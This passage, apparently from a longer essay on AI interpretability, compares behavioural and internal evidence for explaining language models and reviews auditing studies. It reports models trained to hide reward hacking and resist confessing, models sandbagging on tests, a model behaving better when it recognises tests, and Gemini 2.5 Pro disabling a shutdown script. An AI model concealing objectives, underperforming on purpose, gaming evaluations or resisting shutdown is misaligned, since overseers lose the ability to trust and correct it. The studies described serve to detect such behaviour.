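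Another response is to demand stricter causal tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, here P and Q, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. With everything else set to zero, P alone, Q alone, and both together each reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between P and Q, which simplicity cannot break because the two neurons play identical roles in the network.

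Interventions can distinguish between these circuits. When the input is 0, setting P to 1 makes the output 1. A circuit that contains only Q can't predict this, and a circuit that contains only P fails the same test on Q. Only the circuit with both neurons passes every test. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that pass them all exactly, so stricter standards can help narrow down the candidates.

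Méloux and colleagues knew which interventions would help in this example, but finding them in a large model is an open problem, and ruling out every smaller set of heads has already taken a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues also cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) as evidence that methods using more flexible mappings between an algorithm and a network can find explanations even in random networks. When several explanations pass the tests, they recommend reporting all of them. For P and Q, a researcher who had tested only whether each circuit works alone should report that either neuron is enough, instead of naming one.

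Anyone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm has particular reason to want such tests, because nobody can claim to have found that algorithm until the evidence rules out the alternatives.

A third view is that several descriptions can be true together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks each pair and compares the two results. Another checks the first pair, computes the answer directly from all four objects, and passes it on.

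The second circuit never stores whether the second pair matches, but the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine it. Every state of one circuit can therefore be translated into a state of the other. Under a loose enough standard of translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues doubt that every such translation should count, because the matching interventions can be very complicated. They think the choice of which translations to allow should depend on what the explanation is for, including how well it predicts and generalises.

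Some translation between an algorithm and a network is hard to avoid. In a trained network that did this task, researchers couldn't match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of neurons until they rotated the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail.

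This view accounts for descriptions at different levels better than for rival circuits at the same level. "The model detects a plural subject and carries that information to the verb" and "ten neurons detect the plural and head 7 in layer 13 carries it" can both be true of pythia-1b. Two different lists of neurons can also both be correct if each is meant only as a set that is enough to change the verb. If each is meant as a complete list of the neurons that affect the choice between "are" and "is", at most one can be correct, and we can test them by ablating the neurons on which they differ.

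## When is behavioural evidence enough?

Behavioural evidence is enough when the question is about outputs, though it isn't always clear whether a question is only about outputs. For example, we can find how often a model picks the wrong verb by counting its mistakes, but we have to intervene on its neurons to find which ones led to the verb.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the model choose the wrong verb on prompts like these? | Outputs on a random sample of those prompts |
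| Does a plural distractor change the verb? | Outputs on matched prompts |
| Which neurons carry the subject's number? | Interventions on activations |
| Do two correct answers have the same cause? | Interventions on both prompts |
| Which part should a developer edit to change a fact? | Trial edits in several places, checked on outputs |
| How well will the model do on a new kind of prompt? | Possibly either kind |

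A researcher can estimate how often a model makes errors without knowing which circuits produce its answers. Suppose the researcher draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the model gets 30 of them wrong. The error rate is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 random prompts, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

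Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the ones that matter and that the model responds to both in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes several ways these assumptions can fail. Even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can raise a model's score, some models behave better when they detect a test, and developers may update a model after testing it. An average score is also a poor guide to any single answer. Chang and Bergen note that models of a given size and design perform fairly consistently on broad benchmarks but respond unpredictably to specific inputs.

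### Shared causes and places to edit

If the same change to a prompt corrects two kinds of error, the errors may have a common cause. But the change could also affect two separate causes, so researchers have to look inside the model to check.

A circuit that works on both kinds of prompt may still combine separate mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai and Geva (2026) mixed tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms and ran ordinary circuit discovery on the mixture. This could produce a single circuit that merged the mechanisms and was about as faithful as the circuits found for each task alone. Rai and Geva therefore sort the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Across four tasks and three models, the groups' circuits differed in which prompts they worked on. Rai and Geva treat these differences as hypotheses about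 separate mechanisms, which is sensible because circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation.

Deciding where to edit a model also requires access to its internals, but finding the mechanism may not be enough. Editing a fact can work in layers other than those where causal tracing locates it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that an intervention that controls one model may fail on another model or in another setting. A developer who wants a reliable edit should therefore try several locations and check the outputs for side effects, rather than rely on a circuit analysis to choose the location.

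### Predicting answers to new kinds of prompt

Knowing how a model gets a task right might help predict when it will get the task wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was indirect-object identification, in which the model keeps track of whether the answer is the first or second name.

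The researchers first found the part of the residual stream that carries this position. To predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt was right, they copied that part from the model's run on that prompt into its runs on prompts it already answered correctly. If the model then chose the name in the position that the new prompt called for, they predicted a right answer. They reasoned that a model still using its normal method would probably succeed.

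Each prediction method's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Changing the language of the names reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The patching method scored 0.997 on these prompts, compared with at most 0.77 for the model's own confidence and 0.61 for a probe trained on the last token of the prompt.

Patching was the best method on eight of the ten changes tested. It did less well where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, confidence scored 0.81 and patching 0.79. Confidence also scored higher on longer prompts in an instruction-following task, at 0.93 compared with 0.86 for patching.

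Other research also links circuits to success on new inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, reports that how consistently a model uses a circuit can predict whether it handles longer inputs, new structures and new combinations. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that models transfer arithmetic skill between formats more often when the two formats engage the same units. The paper doesn't explain why or identify the algorithm those units carry out. A forecaster could still use the overlap to predict transfer, but couldn't know in advance when it might stop being predictive.

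Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and probes, so they didn't test whether the same effort spent on more prompts would have predicted the errors equally well. A fair contest would go like this:

1. Two teams get the same model and the same budget. One team can only run prompts, while the other can also study the internals.
2. Somebody else writes prompts of a kind that neither team has tested.
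3. Before seeing any outputs, each team states the probability that the model will fail on each prompt.
4. The organisers score the forecasts, then repeat the contest with many behaviours and models.

One suitable score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better. If the model fails on 23% of the new prompts, a team that forecast a 1% chance of failure every time would score 0.226, and a team that forecast 20% would score 0.178.

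Wang and colleagues got similar numbers when they used their GPT-2 circuit to find prompts that would cause errors. Someone could have thought of those prompts without the circuit, and the contest would measure how often people do.

### Each method needs the other

Activation patching starts from a behavioural result. Researchers can patch between "The parent" and "The parents" because they already know that the model changes its verb, and this behaviour gives them a measure, the logit difference between "are" and "is". They then check a proposed circuit by its effect on the same outputs.

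A weakness in the prompts therefore carries over to the circuit. If the subject comes first in every prompt, a circuit that follows the first-noun rule could pass a faithfulness test. Exposing it would require a prompt with the subject in second place. Internal evidence can suggest which prompt to write.

### Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access

In an audit, outsiders examine a model for dangers or faults, and the developer decides how much they can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than inputs and outputs, which is all that black-box access gives them. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data and internal test results.

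Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that only an unusual prompt triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. When auditors do find a failure, they learn little from the outputs about how to repair it.

White-box access adds other ways to search for failures. Gradients show how to adjust an input to make a failure more likely, and further training can bring out abilities that don't normally appear in a model's outputs. Internal evidence might also support a claim that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against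 such flattery than any list of harmless replies.

The example supports a conclusion only when the classifier fails to find the information, and only if the classifier is good enough to find it when it is there. If a classifier succeeded, the model might still not use the information about the user, as with any probe.

Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If an auditor assumes the test prompts are a random sample of ordinary users' prompts, the auditor can put an upper limit on the failure rate among those users. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest when an attacker chooses the prompts, because random sampling can't limit what the attacker could achieve.

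*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents the case for black-box audits. These audits test the system as it will actually behave, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of giving outsiders deeper access. The paper calls black-box access "minimally necessary" and examines which situations require more. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a danger but propose that auditors work through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices. They also accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, though the two tend to find different failures.

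### What auditors find with and without internals

Since 2025, researchers have tested the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores without doing what the scorer wanted (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool helped, and the test can't be repeated with people who know the answer.

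In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator so they could run each audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version further, by one of two methods, not to confess to its behaviour.

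The agent could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without a chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
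| Many varied prompts with the start of the model's reply already written | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Other internal tools did better than honesty steering, but their value depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

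One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of this model, the agent found it in only one of 16 runs by chatting, but in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Features for AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's replies confirmed the suspicion. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's messages helped the agent find this, but no internal tool did.

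The agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best current models, so a better one might get more from the same features. The hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

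*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reports a similar ranking for models that concealed a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Making the model continue a reply that began "My secret is:" was among the most effective methods. Internal methods also helped consistently, but less. The auditor in this study knew what kind of secret to look for, which may explain why internal evidence was easier to use than in *AuditBench*.

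Black-box evidence did much worse in a study of sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models and asked which were underperforming. The investigators classified one correctly. They relied heavily on transcripts and prompting, which made harmless models look suspicious. Probes on the activations correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. Once the investigators could train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

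With so few models, the scores mean little. The most useful method was further training on correct answers, which restored the hidden abilities of every sandbagging model but sometimes improved harmless models too. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument about access, since training requires control of the weights. It doesn't support circuit analysis in particular, because the training didn't require knowing how the model hid its abilities.

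Investigators could win any of these games by describing the behaviour correctly, without naming the components responsible or knowing anything about the neurons behind it.

### Do researchers need full circuits?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by the progress and listed self-repair among the obstacles. It now starts with the simplest method that might work, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and tries something more complicated only if that fails.

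Its main example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. This could have been an attempt at self-preservation, but the model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown had priority, the model always complied, so they did not investigate further.

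The prompt change is a causal test that answers the practical question without locating any components. But the researchers got the idea for it from the model's written reasoning, which will be less helpful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

In another example from the same post, behavioural evidence was not enough. On Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had to change the model's internals, but they didn't need to identify a circuit. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% is uncertain, since steering can have side effects, and some other directions stopped the model from mentioning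 tests without making it behave worse.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* also presents mechanistic analysis as a complement to methods that take less work, and gives it a larger role when someone needs to find a hidden intention, show that an ability is absent or give a guarantee that extends beyond the tested inputs. Claims of these kinds are the hardest to support with any method, and incomplete circuits can't support them yet.

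In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the larger goal of understanding a model's full mechanism. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to predict when it will fail on a very different future model. A commenter on the essay adds that relying on a simple signal of bad behaviour can lead models to hide that signal, and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

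One commenter there replies that models contain too much detail about the world for anyone to understand fully, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations unreliable. But a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that judging research by its foreseeable uses would have ruled out work like Newton's and Darwin's. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts points to existing uses, such as better model designs inspired by induction heads. Those designs needed only a partial understanding, so they are a better reason to study internals than to map circuits completely.

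Gao's best evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. The GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects has 26 heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they did this in models they had trained to have few connections, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models. The case for full circuits would be much stronger if a circuit revealed a fault in an ordinary model that prompting, probing and steering had missed.
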